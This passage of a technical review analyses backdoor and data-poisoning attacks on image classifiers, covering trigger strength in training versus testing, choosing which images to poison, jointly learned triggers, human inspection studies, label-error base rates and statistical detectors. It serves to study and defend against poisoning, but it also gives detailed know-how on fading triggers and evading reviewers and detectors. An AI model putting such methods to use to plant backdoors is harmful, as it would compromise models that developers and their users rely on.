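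Such a trigger can be faint in each value but distinct when the values are combined. Truong and Le limit the change in any value to 0.15 and allow changes in 20% of the values, about 614 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The starting noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a change of 0.15 doesn't make any single value look unusual. If all 614 values move by the full 0.15, the trigger's L2 norm is 0.15 × √614, or about 3.7. The trigger then shifts the noise by 3.7 standard deviations along its own direction, so a model that combines the values along that direction could tell triggered noise from clean noise with an error rate of about 3%.

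This doesn't show that someone inspecting a training set would miss such a trigger. The attacker owns the fine-tuning data, so nobody else has to see the poisoned images, and the "faint" trigger is hidden in noise instead of in a photograph. Truong and Le ran the comparison at only one setting of the limits, so it doesn't show how much ASR an even fainter trigger would lose. The poison rate needed also depends heavily on the type of model. On noise-conditional score networks, a related type of generator, TooBad needed a poison rate of 25% for an ASR of 69%, and the older attacks had an ASR of 0% until the rate reached 50%.

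## Stronger triggers at test time, sample choice and control of training

Attackers can also make a faint trigger work without improving its pattern, by strengthening it at test time, choosing which images to poison, or taking over the training. However, a stronger trigger is easier to notice in the inputs the attacker submits later, choosing images requires knowledge of the dataset, and taking over the training requires more access.

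### Faint in training, strong at test time

Someone who inspects a dataset sees only the training trigger, because the attacker applies the test trigger later, to inputs that perhaps nobody looks at. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash argue that at test time it matters more that a trigger is practical than that it is invisible, so they hide it only in the poisoned training images, which contain no explicit trigger. According to *Sleeper Agent* (2021), however, the method works only for hand-picked pairs of classes, and only when the victim adapts a pretrained network that the attacker knows.

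Turner and colleagues used a simpler version, which they credit to the 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues. They poisoned CIFAR-10 by adding their corner pattern, at an amplitude of 16 levels, to all four corners of distorted but correctly labelled images, and trained with data augmentation. They then tested each model with the faint pattern and with the full black-and-white one. Wherever the faint pattern had an ASR above 20%, the full pattern raised it to nearly 100%.

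In the toy model, the trigger's effect on the score is proportional to the product of its training and test amplitudes, a_train · a_test. Halving the amplitude only in training therefore doubles the number of poisoned images needed, while halving it in both training and testing quadruples the number. Fading the full pattern to 16 levels only in training should require 8 times as many images, instead of 64 times as many if it is also faded at test time.

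The toy model also suggests why 20% was enough. An ASR of 20% means the faint trigger outweighed the natural content of the easiest fifth of the test images. The full pattern has about eight times the effect, so it also flips images whose content counteracts it up to eight times as strongly, which could well be nearly all of them. But if training has left the weight on the trigger near zero, an eightfold increase in its effect achieves little. Turner and colleagues still needed at least 300 poisoned images for the faint-trigger attack to succeed, whereas 75 were enough on half the classes with the fully visible pattern.

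### Varying the two strengths separately

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that attacks with a fixed trigger are vulnerable when the test trigger differs from the training trigger, and explored this as a defence. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, systematically varied trigger strength in training and at test time. They found that some mismatches help the attacker, although researchers have often assumed that a mismatch harms the attack.

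They tested seven attacks. BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack appear in earlier sections. SIG adds a faint wave pattern, Compress uses the side effects of JPEG compression, and Styled applies a photo filter. For each attack, they trained one model at each of several trigger strengths and tested every model at every strength. "Strength" could mean opacity, patch size, wave amplitude or the amount of distortion. The data were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces, with a poison rate of 10% for the faces and 5% for the rest. The resulting grids of ASR values have four regions:

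| Region | Strengths | ASR | Reading in the toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not converged | Too weak for the model to learn the trigger | Low | The weight on the trigger stays near zero |
| Generalising | Test trigger stronger than training trigger | High | A learned weight multiplies a larger input |
| Matched | Roughly equal | High | The test trigger has the effect the model learned in training |
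| Overfitting | Test trigger weaker than training trigger | Falls as the gap grows | The weight is only as large as the strong trigger required |

The toy model can explain the last region. Suppose the content of a truck picture lowers the score by 5, and training continues until triggered trucks score +3. The trigger then contributes 8 at its training amplitude and 8 · a_test/a_train at any other. It must offset the 5 from the content, so the backdoor works down to 5/8, or about 63%, of the training strength. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues trained a model on a fully opaque square patch and measured an ASR of 91.6% at a test opacity of 0.7, against 99.7% at full opacity.

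For a fixed test strength, the ASR therefore rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. A stronger trigger is at first easier to learn, but past some point it lets the network fit the poisoned images with a smaller weight. Lin and colleagues call the fall overfitting, though in the toy model it involves no memorisation. Their own explanation is based on the neurons that carry the backdoor, whose activations on triggered and clean images move further apart as the test trigger gets stronger.

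The next table shows how much ASR a stronger test trigger recovers for the square patch on CIFAR-10. The ASR seems to include test images from the target class, since failed attacks score about 10%.

| Training opacity | ASR at the same test opacity | ASR at full test opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67.7% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The Blend trigger could be even fainter in training. An overlay with an opacity of 0.07 in training and 0.3 at test time had an ASR of 99.0%, compared with 99.9% for 0.3 in both. These results come from 2,500 poisoned images, many more than the attack needs, so they don't show how far an attacker with 75 images could fade the training trigger.

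Even with 2,500 images, a square patch with an opacity of 0.3 in training and at test time had an ASR of 11.8%, no better than a failed attack. Turner and colleagues had succeeded with a much fainter pattern and 300 images. The pattern may explain part of the difference, because photographs contain many pale spots but few small black-and-white checks. In a 2025 study of clean-label attacks, covered below, alternating black-and-white patches also had a much higher ASR than patches of a single colour.

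Strengthening a trigger can also make it less effective if it changes the trigger's shape. On the larger face images, enlarging a patch at test time sometimes lowered the ASR. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the larger patch overlapping too little with the one the model had learned. White rings had this problem, while a fan-shaped flower generalised better. In the toy model, only the component of the test trigger in the direction of the training trigger has an effect. Increasing the opacity increases that component, but moving or reshaping the trigger may not. This is probably why the 2020 warning about inconsistent triggers and the 2025 results can both be right.

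A strong test trigger can expose the person presenting it. This matters if a guard is watching a camera, but hardly at all if an attacker uploads an image that only software reads. In some settings the attacker has to use a stronger trigger. Lin and colleagues tested photographs of physical triggers (stickers and translucent pink plastic sheets) on models that had learned digital triggers. The attacks succeeded only when the physical trigger was stronger than the one in training, and the ASR was generally lower than with digital images.

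A strong test trigger may also fool a model that has no backdoor, especially if the attacker optimised it. *BackWeak* (2025) shows this for attacks that pass from a large "teacher" network to a smaller "student". One earlier attack's trigger had an effect of more than 70% on clean CIFAR-10 models. Another attack reached an ASR of 50% on the student only when its trigger was allowed to change pixels by at least 24 levels, and by then the trigger also had a strong effect on a clean teacher. Reports of an amplified trigger's ASR should therefore include the effect of the same trigger, at the same strength, on a clean model.

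### Mixing strengths in the training data

Lin and colleagues also poisoned CIFAR-10 with the same patch at two opacities. Each poisoned set made up 10% of the training data. In the mixed sets, half the poisoned images had a patch opacity of 0.1 and the other half a higher one. They then tested a ResNet-18 across the range of opacities and recorded the worst and average ASR.

| Training opacity | Worst ASR | Average ASR |
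|---|---|---|
| Best single opacity | 10.6% | 84.7% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.8% | 99.1% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 67.0% | 92.8% |

The paper's main result on mixing is a rise in worst-case ASR from 10.61% to 92.77%. In the abstract, the opacities for this result are 1.0 and 0.1, but in the results table they are 0.7 and 0.1. If the ASR includes the target class, the two rates correspond to about 1% and 92% under this report's definition.

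A patch at an opacity of 0.1 is too weak to plant a backdoor by itself. In a mixed set, the network first learns to use the patch from the half with stronger patches. The faint images still have a high error at that point, so training on them keeps increasing the patch's weight until the trigger works at an opacity of 0.1. This helps an attacker who wants a faint trigger at test time, or one that survives compression and poor lighting. It doesn't hide the poison in the dataset, because 2,500 training images carry a patch at an opacity of 0.4 or more.

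Lin and colleagues also found that mismatched trigger strengths got past many detectors, but faint training triggers left backdoors that were easier to find by scanning the finished model. Even when the training trigger was faded, a defence for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, described in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), identified at least 88% of the poisoned nodes and cut the ASR to 0%.

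### Choosing which images to poison

Most attackers in these studies pick the images to poison at random, but some images implant the backdoor more effectively than others. In the toy model, a poisoned image changes the trigger weight in proportion to its remaining error r. With a dirty label, a very clear picture of a truck is useful because the trigger has to become strong to outweigh it. With a clean label, an ambiguous picture of a bird works better than a clear one, for the same reason that Turner and colleagues distorted their images.

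Zhu and colleagues turned this into a selection method for dirty-label attacks. The attacker trains a stand-in network on a poisoned dataset for one epoch, then scores every image outside the target class. The score is the network's error on the triggered copy against the target label, minus its error on the clean image against the true label. A high score means the network classifies the clean image well but has not yet learned to give the triggered copy the target label. The attacker poisons the highest scorers from each class, trains for another epoch and repeats this 15 times. An earlier method, which counts how often a network forgets an image, took 10 rounds of 60 epochs.

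The stand-in model was a ResNet-18 and the victim model was a ResNet-34. The table compares learned sample choice with random choice, which was the baseline in the earlier comparison of triggers.

| Dataset | Attack | Poison rate | Random choice | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | Blend | 0.199% | 66.7% | 82.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BadNets | 0.995% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSBA | 0.199% | 34.3% | 33.7% |
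| Tiny-ImageNet | SSBA | 0.796% | 81.6% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 0.216% | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.216% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSBA | 0.432% | 20.3% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets, a different target for each class | 0.216% | 0.9% | 36.6% |

For Blend on Tiny-ImageNet, random choice would need a poisoning rate of roughly 0.53%, by interpolation, to match the learned choice at 0.199%, which is about 2.7 times as much poison. SSBA, the only trigger of the three that people can't readily see, gained much less from the learned choice. It gained nothing at the lowest rate on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 its gain of under three points was smaller than the spread between runs with random choice. Its larger gains came at higher rates on Tiny-ImageNet, where the network was already learning the trigger fairly well.

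Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a few images with a fixed trigger contain too little information to plant the backdoor, whichever images the attacker picks. Selection therefore helps least when few images are poisoned, although that is when it would be most useful for a faint trigger.

The attacker also has to see the entire training set, because the method ranks all of it. Someone who contributes a few hundred images to a collection of unknown content can't use this method. Choosing samples this way may also make the poison easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues found that their method prefers images that a clean network classifies confidently, and that the chosen images within a class resemble one another. A clear truck labelled "bird" is a more obvious mistake than a blurry one, so a reviewer who checks it is more likely to notice the wrong label.

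### Hard images in clean-label attacks

Sample choice matters more when the labels stay correct. *Wicked Oddities* showed with Narcissus that hard images work far better than easy ones. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended this to several kinds of trigger.

They first train a network on clean data and count how often each target-class image goes from correctly to wrongly classified. They then add a second measure, which favours images that the network confuses with many classes instead of always the same one. The idea is that training on a bird mistaken only for an aeroplane teaches the network to use the trigger against aeroplane features, while training on a bird mistaken for many things teaches it to use the trigger against many classes.

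The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned (500 images, or 10% of the target class). The last two columns are for triggers that reduce the number of colour levels, as BppAttack does, either in the blue channel only or in all three channels by different amounts.

| How the attacker chose the images | Patch | Blend | Fewer blue levels | Fewer levels, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
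| At random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| By forgetting alone | 71.7% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 78.1% |
| Best combination of both measures | 82.1% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

With the same number of poisoned images, the colour triggers went from failing completely to succeeding over 80% of the time. SSBA showed no comparable improvement in the dirty-label experiments, probably because a mislabelled image already forces the network to look for another cue.

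Most of the gain came from choosing hard images, and the evidence for the second measure is weaker. Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways to combine the measures, and the best one differs between triggers. With randomly chosen images, the ASR for the patch at a 1% rate is 37.2% in one of their comparisons and 20.5% in another, so a ten-point difference between two selection rules may not mean much.

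They report an extreme result for Narcissus, an ASR of 96.1% for one target class from two poisoned images out of 50,000. Narcissus optimises its trigger to point toward that class, so here too the result needs to be compared with the trigger's ASR on a clean model.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing images in which the trigger is hard to see, for example by putting a black patch on pictures that already have a dark corner. Combining this with their other improvements lowered the patch's ASR from 86.2% to 77.7% at the 1% rate, but using it alone at a 2.5% rate raised the ASR from 34.1% to 70.4%. They suggest that the class's own features compete less with the trigger when the image already resembles it.

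The choice of colour channel involved a similar trade-off. People are less sensitive to blue than to red or green, so Wu and colleagues hid the trigger in the blue channel. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, reducing only the blue channel to 8 levels gave an ASR of 68.6%, compared with 72.2% for green and 84.1% for red. The trigger was hardest to learn in the least visible channel, although the gap between blue and green is small.

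For these methods, the attacker needs only the images of one class and a network to rank them. That network does not have to match the victim's, as rankings transferred among two ResNets, a VGG16 and a DenseNet121. The advantage shrinks when the attacker has to poison a large part of the class, because there is less choice over which images to use. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 images, the best rule raised the patch's ASR from 7.5% to 80.5% with 100 poisoned images, and from 51.5% to 85.1% with 250.

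### Learning the trigger and the classifier together

An attacker who runs the training can do much more. In *LIRA* (2021), Doan, Lao and colleagues trained the classifier together with a trigger generator, a small network that takes an image and returns a faint noise pattern made for that image.

Training has two stages. In the first, the classifier learns from clean images with their true labels and from triggered copies with the target label, while the generator learns to produce noise that makes the current classifier predict the target label. The classifier is trained on noise from the updated generator only after each epoch, which keeps the two from changing too quickly in response to each other. After 50 epochs, the attacker freezes the generator and trains only the classifier.

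Doan and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.005, which is just over one brightness level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The ASR was 100% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy matched that of a clean model. They also tried limits from 0.001 to 0.1 and found no significant difference in performance.

This can be consistent with the evidence that faint triggers are harder to learn, because the attacker has changed almost every other quantity that matters. The classifier's training loss weights clean and triggered images equally, which is like a poison rate of 50%, compared with 0.15% for a data-only attacker who alters 75 CIFAR-10 images. In the toy model, the effect grows as p·a²·t, so 333 times as much poison allows a trigger about 18 times fainter with the same number of steps. A one-level trigger under LIRA's schedule would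 then be comparable to one of about 18 levels for the data-only attacker.

The generator also adapts to the classifier's current weights. In a data-only attack, the developer starts from weights the attacker never sees, and the trigger cannot change once the images are in the dataset. The attacker in *LIRA* can adjust the noise whenever the classifier responds poorly and keep training until both goals are met.

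Controlling the training isn't enough if triggered images stay rare. Wu and colleagues tested BppAttack with changed labels and control of training, but at a poison rate of 2.5% its ASR was only 12.5%. They may not have tuned BppAttack carefully, since it was a weak baseline in their study, but the result suggests that LIRA succeeds partly because it uses many triggered images.

The strongest data-only results for faint optimised triggers also involve larger pixel changes. LIRA's limit on these changes implies a PSNR of at least 46 decibels. The IU attack poisons only the dataset, and its faintest setting guaranteed a PSNR of at least 34 decibels, which allowed pixel changes about four times as large on average.

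LIRA is therefore evidence that a network can hold a backdoor with a nearly invisible trigger, and that someone who buys or downloads a finished model can't rely on seeing the trigger in test inputs. Like results from WaNet's original schedule, it doesn't show that an attacker could plant the same backdoor by adding poisoned images to someone else's dataset. The missing experiment is to freeze LIRA's generator, add its images to a dataset at a low poison rate, and measure the ASR of a new network that an independent developer trains from scratch.

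## What people can find by inspecting training images

Someone checking a training set can look for something odd in an image or for a label that doesn't match the image. The tests with human participants described here cover only the image, although the label is often the better clue. These checks also miss any trigger that the attacker strengthens only at test time.

### WaNet's original test

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, took 25 pictures from a set of German traffic signs, made an altered copy of each and mixed all 50 together. They explained the attack to 40 people and asked them whether each image was genuine. They did the same for four older attacks, collecting 2,000 answers per attack. The fooling rate is the share of wrong answers, and because half the images were altered, guessing would give an overall rate of 50% on average.

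| Attack | Wrong on altered images | Wrong on clean images | Wrong on all images (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blend overlay | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| SIG, faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Refool, reflections | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

Participants could often see the warp, though it is much harder to see than the older triggers. They missed 38.6% of the warped images, called 17.4% of the clean images altered, and were right on 72% of all images. People who couldn't see the warp would call warped and clean images altered equally often, so at the 17.4% rate they would have missed about 83% of the warped ones. Nguyen and Tran instead compare the 38.6% with the 50% of random selection and describe it as not far from that.

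Traffic signs may have made the warped images easier to spot, because people know what shape a sign should be. The images people caught most often included a circular sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. A warp is probably harder to spot in a photograph of a bird, because people don't know its exact outline in advance.

The Blend result also shows that researchers use the word "invisible" loosely. Wu and colleagues list Blend among the invisible triggers in *BackdoorBench*, but Nguyen and Tran's participants missed it only 1.4% of the time.

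### A clean-label test at the chance level

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on developers who enlarge a small dataset with generated images. The generator, Stable Diffusion, makes four new versions of each training picture, and the attacker alters the generator's internal representation so that some versions carry a trigger but keep their correct labels. The attacker poisons 20% of the target class, which is about 2% of a training set with ten classes and about 0.1% of one with 196 car models. The attack success rate was 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10, 72% on ten ImageNet classes and 40% on the cars.

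For each of these datasets, they assembled 200 groups of one poisoned and four clean images. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and asked them to pick out the poisoned image. The fooling rates, meaning the percentages of wrong picks, were 80.8%, 80.4% and 79.5%, compared with 80% for random guessing. If every participant judged every group, each rate is based on 4,000 answers, and all three are within the range expected from guessing.

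Xiang and colleagues say they followed WaNet's protocol, but the tests differ. Nguyen and Tran's participants judged images one by one, and the set included the original of each altered image. In Xiang and colleagues' 2026 test, the poisoned image appeared among four different pictures. Choosing one image out of five has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on how readily a participant calls an image altered. But five unrelated pictures differ from one another much more than the trigger changes any one of them. Generated images also have flaws, which Xiang and colleagues say make triggers harder to identify, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs.

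The test also had no control. Xiang and colleagues report a fooling rate only for their own attack, and a result at the chance level can mean either that nobody could see the trigger or that participants weren't trying. A few groups with an obvious patch would have distinguished the two. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran into participants who didn't seem to be trying when they ran 200 questionnaires for *Hide and Seek* on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The workers said "different" about half the time, both for pairs of identical images and for pairs that had nothing in common, and Liu and colleagues stopped using the marketplace.

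### Other tests by the designers of attacks

In both tests, the researchers evaluated an attack they had designed. Several smaller tests share this weakness and have other problems.

*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) covers attacks on data from sensors that record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The researchers showed 25 participants sets of four images, one of them compromised. On average, 84% found the trigger of one type, but only 4% found the faintest trigger of another, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If each person made one choice, there is less than a 1% chance that at most one of 25 guessers would pick the right image. Something other than the trigger, perhaps an odd-looking clean image, probably drew people's attention. With so few images, the results can depend on quirks of those images as much as on how visible the trigger is.

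*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes an attack that edits an object, such as a harness, into a picture. In its study, 40 participants had to tell ten pictures with an edited harness from ten that originally contained one. For the rival attacks, they had to tell ten altered pictures from ten clean ones. The participants' task was therefore different, and probably harder, for the new attack.

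*Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) compares attacks by the share of poisoned images that 22 participants thought were poisoned. A low share is hard to interpret without the share of clean images they thought were poisoned, because cautious participants rarely call any image poisoned.

### An independent study

Liu and colleagues tested 20 attacks published by other researchers, in 23 settings and on six datasets. About half were backdoor attacks, and the rest alter test inputs to fool a clean model. Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgments. One group saw each image beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three clean images from the same dataset and then judged single images as benign or suspicious. A third group judged single images without any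 for comparison.

| Participants saw | Clean images flagged | All attacks | Square patch | Instagram filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original alongside | 5.2% | 75.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 28.5% |
| Three clean examples | 12.5% | 62.2% | 99.1% | 33–39% | 17.8% |
| Nothing else | 23.7% | 67.9% | 98.6% | 33–39% | 32.6% |

Most of the attacks were easy to notice. Nearly everyone saw that a picture altered with the Instagram filter, which recolours the whole image, differed from the original, but most people accepted it as an ordinary photograph when they didn't have the original to compare.

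WaNet was the hardest backdoor to spot in all three groups. Without the original image for comparison, participants flagged warped images about 1.4 times as often as clean ones. With the original, the ratio was 5.4, but they still accepted more than 70% of the warped images. The median participant spent 91 seconds on 20 pairs, under five seconds each, so a patient reviewer who enlarges the pictures might do better. Nguyen and Tran's participants caught a higher share of warped images, 61%, probably because they knew which attack to expect and saw it in half of the images.

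Anyone who has the original image can use a program to subtract one picture from the other instead of relying on eyesight. But developers seldom have the original unless their dataset is a copy of a public one, so the second and third groups are closer to the usual case. Suppose a reviewer like those in the second group judges 300 images from a set in which 5% carry the warp, the rate Huang and colleagues used. On average, the sample has 15 warped images and 285 clean ones, and the reviewer flags 2.7 of the warped images and about 36 of the clean ones. Only 7% of the flagged images are warped, hardly more than the 5% in the whole sample, so the reviewer learns almost nothing from the pictures alone.

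The dataset also affects what people notice. Small patches, overlays and warps were harder to see in the larger ImageNet photographs, and noise was harder to see in busy pictures than on a plain background. When participants had no examples to compare with, false alarm rates ranged from under 5.5% on ImageNet to 48.8% on a set of digits pasted over coloured textures.

Liu and colleagues conclude that people would notice noise of 8 levels out of 255 over the whole picture. The clean-label triggers of Luo and colleagues needed noise of up to 15 levels to reach an attack success rate above 85%. LIRA's noise of about one level is well below 8, but its attacker controls the training.

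### Image scores are a poor substitute for people

Liu and colleagues also checked how well 24 image measures predict what people notice. When people could see the original image alongside, the rank correlation between an attack's PSNR and its detection rate was −0.82, meaning that attacks with higher PSNR were detected less often. The correlation weakened to −0.59 when people saw three clean examples instead, and to −0.48 when they saw none. LPIPS did somewhat better in those two conditions, at 0.64 and 0.59. These scores compare an image with its original, so they best predict people's judgments when people can make the same comparison.

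Some 2026 papers still assess stealthiness with scores alone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes triggers with LPIPS values of up to 0.29 as well within the threshold for imperceptibility. The square patch that 99% of participants flagged had an LPIPS of only 0.07, although the two studies may have computed the score differently. Lin and colleagues call an IU trigger minimally visible at a PSNR of 28 decibels. The noise-based attacks on clean models in *Hide and Seek* had average PSNRs of 30 to 44 decibels, and participants with three clean examples still flagged 49% of those images. People might therefore find IU's triggers much more visible than one would expect from its scores.

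### When the label gives the poison away

In a dirty-label attack, people can spot a poisoned image by its wrong label, however faint the trigger is. Wu and colleagues classify 11 of the 16 attacks in *BackdoorBench* as having invisible triggers, but 8 of those 11 use labels that don't match the image.

Turner and colleagues showed in 2019 that it takes little effort to find mislabelled poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to compute the loss on every image in a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000, 100 of which were poisoned. The loss is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability, as it should for a truck labelled "bird". They then inspected the images with the highest loss.

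The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random 300 would include 0.6 on average, so the filter made each look about 33 times as productive. It still left about 80 poisoned images in the set, and 280 of the 300 images on the shortlist were not poisoned. A classifier trained on so few images makes many mistakes, and a better one would probably push more of the poison to the top. The filter never uses the trigger, so making the trigger fainter doesn't help the attacker get past it. It does require some images that the developer can trust. (Automated detectors, including one that uses a language model to compare an image's content with its label, belong to the next section.)

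### How many images to check

A reviewer without a filter has to sample at random. If a share p of the images is poisoned and the reviewer recognises every poisoned image they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n images is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses this formula for 300 images.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Average found in 300 | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one |
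|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 75 | 0.45 | 36% | 8% | about 2,000 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 1.5 | 78% | 44% | about 600 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 98% | about 150 |

The lowest rate is enough for a visible patch in some setups, and Xie and colleagues used 2% for hidden messages. In the toy model, an attacker who halves a trigger's amplitude needs 300 poisoned images instead of 75, which raises the reviewer's chance of finding one from 36% to 84%. Fading the trigger in a dirty-label attack therefore makes the poison easier for anyone who checks labels to find.

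The number of poisoned images a reviewer finds is proportional to r·p, where p is the share of training images that are poisoned and r is the share of those that the reviewer recognises. Fading the trigger makes the attack harder to find only if r falls by a larger factor than p rises. If the poisoned images have wrong labels, r stays close to 1 whatever the trigger looks like, because the reviewer can see that the labels don't match the images.

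A person can check a sample of training images quickly. The median participant in the second group of *Hide and Seek* took 66 seconds for 20 images. At that pace, 2,000 images would take just under two hours and the whole CIFAR-10 training set about 46 hours, though also checking each label might take longer.

### Honest label errors

Ordinary datasets also contain wrong labels, so a wrong label does not prove an attack, although the figures above treat it as proof. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag likely errors in ten datasets and had five people check each flagged image. They confirmed errors in 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test images and 5.83% of ImageNet's validation images, and estimated an average of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. These are lower bounds, because people checked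 only what the algorithm had flagged.

Later estimates are higher. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A developer who pays for only one label per image should expect more errors than the published CIFAR-10 has. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) drew one person's answer at random for each CIFAR-10 test image, and 5.1% of those labels were wrong.

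If CIFAR-10's training labels are as accurate as its test labels, a random sample of 300 images contains 1.6 accidental labeling errors on average, and 80% of such samples contain at least one. A reviewer who treated a single wrong label as a sign of an attack would therefore be suspicious of most clean samples. An attack at a poison rate of 0.15% adds only 0.45 wrong labels to the sample on average. At ImageNet's 12% label error rate, a sample of 300 contains about 36 accidental errors, and a reviewer counting them would not notice a few more.

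The pattern of label errors is more informative than their number. Honest mistakes mostly occur between similar classes. Northcutt and colleagues note that a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player", and *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) notes that people labelling CIFAR-10 confuse a dog with a deer more readily than with an aeroplane. The usual dirty-label attack gives images from every other class the same target label, so a truck, a frog and a ship all labelled "bird" are much stronger evidence of an attack than three dogs labelled "cat".

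A reviewer needs to see at least two poisoned images to notice a pattern. A sample of 300 images has a 98% chance of containing that many at a poison rate of 2%, but only an 8% chance at 0.15%. An attacker could also imitate honest errors by poisoning only images from a class that resembles the target. This would probably lower the ASR, since Li, Sun and colleagues found that it dropped when the attacker could poison images from only a few classes.

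A reviewer can also look for the pattern by sampling each label separately. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits ordinary mislabelling in this way. It groups the CIFAR-10 training images by label and by how far other annotators agree with that label, then narrows its estimate of the error rate as people check more images. An unusually high error rate for one label would be a reason to look more closely at that class.

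A loss-based filter also shortlists honest labeling errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that models tend to get wrong, are mislabeled. If CIFAR-10's training set has the same error rate as its test set, it contains about 270 honest errors. If the filter of Turner and colleagues caught a fifth of these, as it did of the poisoned images, its 300-image shortlist would include about 54 honest errors and 20 poisoned images. The true number of honest errors is probably lower, because they tend to be between similar classes, and labeling a deer as a dog produces a lower loss than labeling a truck as a bird.

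### What clean labels cost the attacker

A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct, so reviewers can recognise a poisoned image only by what they see in the picture. The attacker usually has to poison more images, though. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack with a faint corner pattern needed about four times as many as the standard attack. At that ratio, the attacker is better off only if reviewers recognise fewer than a quarter of the clean-label images.

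It is uncertain whether people can spot the poisoned images in clean-label attacks. Turner and colleagues report that all the images they inspected fitted their labels, but they were judging their own attack, and an image can fit its label and still look tampered with. Liu and colleagues found that participants easily detected the poisoned images of clean-label attacks, with or without clean examples for comparison. Their study included Hidden Trigger, whose poisoned images are supposed to look natural, but not Turner and colleagues' attack. Their explanation is that a weak change to an image doesn't teach the network a strong feature, so attackers end up making visible changes.

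The fooling rates reported by Xiang and colleagues are the main evidence for the view that people can't recognise poisoned images by inspecting them. In their ten-class datasets, a random sample of 300 images contains about six poisoned ones, all correctly labelled. If people can do no better than guess, a reviewer who checks such a sample will almost certainly see some poisoned images but be unable to recognise them.

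## Detection by statistics and by learning speed

Automated tests for poisoned data can examine a model trained on the data, or the training process itself, and find some triggers that human reviewers miss. Most of these tests rely on signs that the model learned a trigger quickly and strongly, so they tend to be worse at finding triggers that the model learns slowly.

### What statistical tests catch

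*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 detectors on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Every attack had an ASR above 90% before detection. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each of four detectors flagged. Spectral signatures flags images whose representations in a trained model lie far out along the main direction of variation. Activation clustering sorts the representations into groups and removes a suspicious group. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the images with the lowest loss, and the RPP detector measures how much the model's answer changes under noise.

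| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Anti-Backdoor Learning | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.1% | 97.8% | 86.4% | 98.5% |
| Blend overlay | 91.8% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| ISSBA hidden message | 45.5% | 51.2% | 52.8% | 94.6% |
| WaNet warp | 59.6% | 23.1% | 78.6% | 93.7% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 12.1% | 9.3% | 1.8% | 96.1% |

People can miss a trigger that a program detects easily, as happened with the warp. In *Hide and Seek*, participants accepted more than two thirds of the warped images, but RPP flagged 94% of them, along with 6.5% of the clean images. The three older detectors did much better on the visible triggers than on the hidden message. They were close to useless on Narcissus, where activation clustering flagged 9.3% of the poisoned images and 26.7% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking images at random.

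### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (Li, Lyu et al., 2021) is a two-stage method that exploits the tendency of networks to fit poisoned images faster than clean ones.

1. In the early epochs, the developer trains with a loss that resists falling below a set level. When the loss on an image drops below the level, training pushes it back up. Clean images hover around the level, while the loss on strongly poisoned images falls so fast that many end up below it. The developer then sets aside the images with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the training set.
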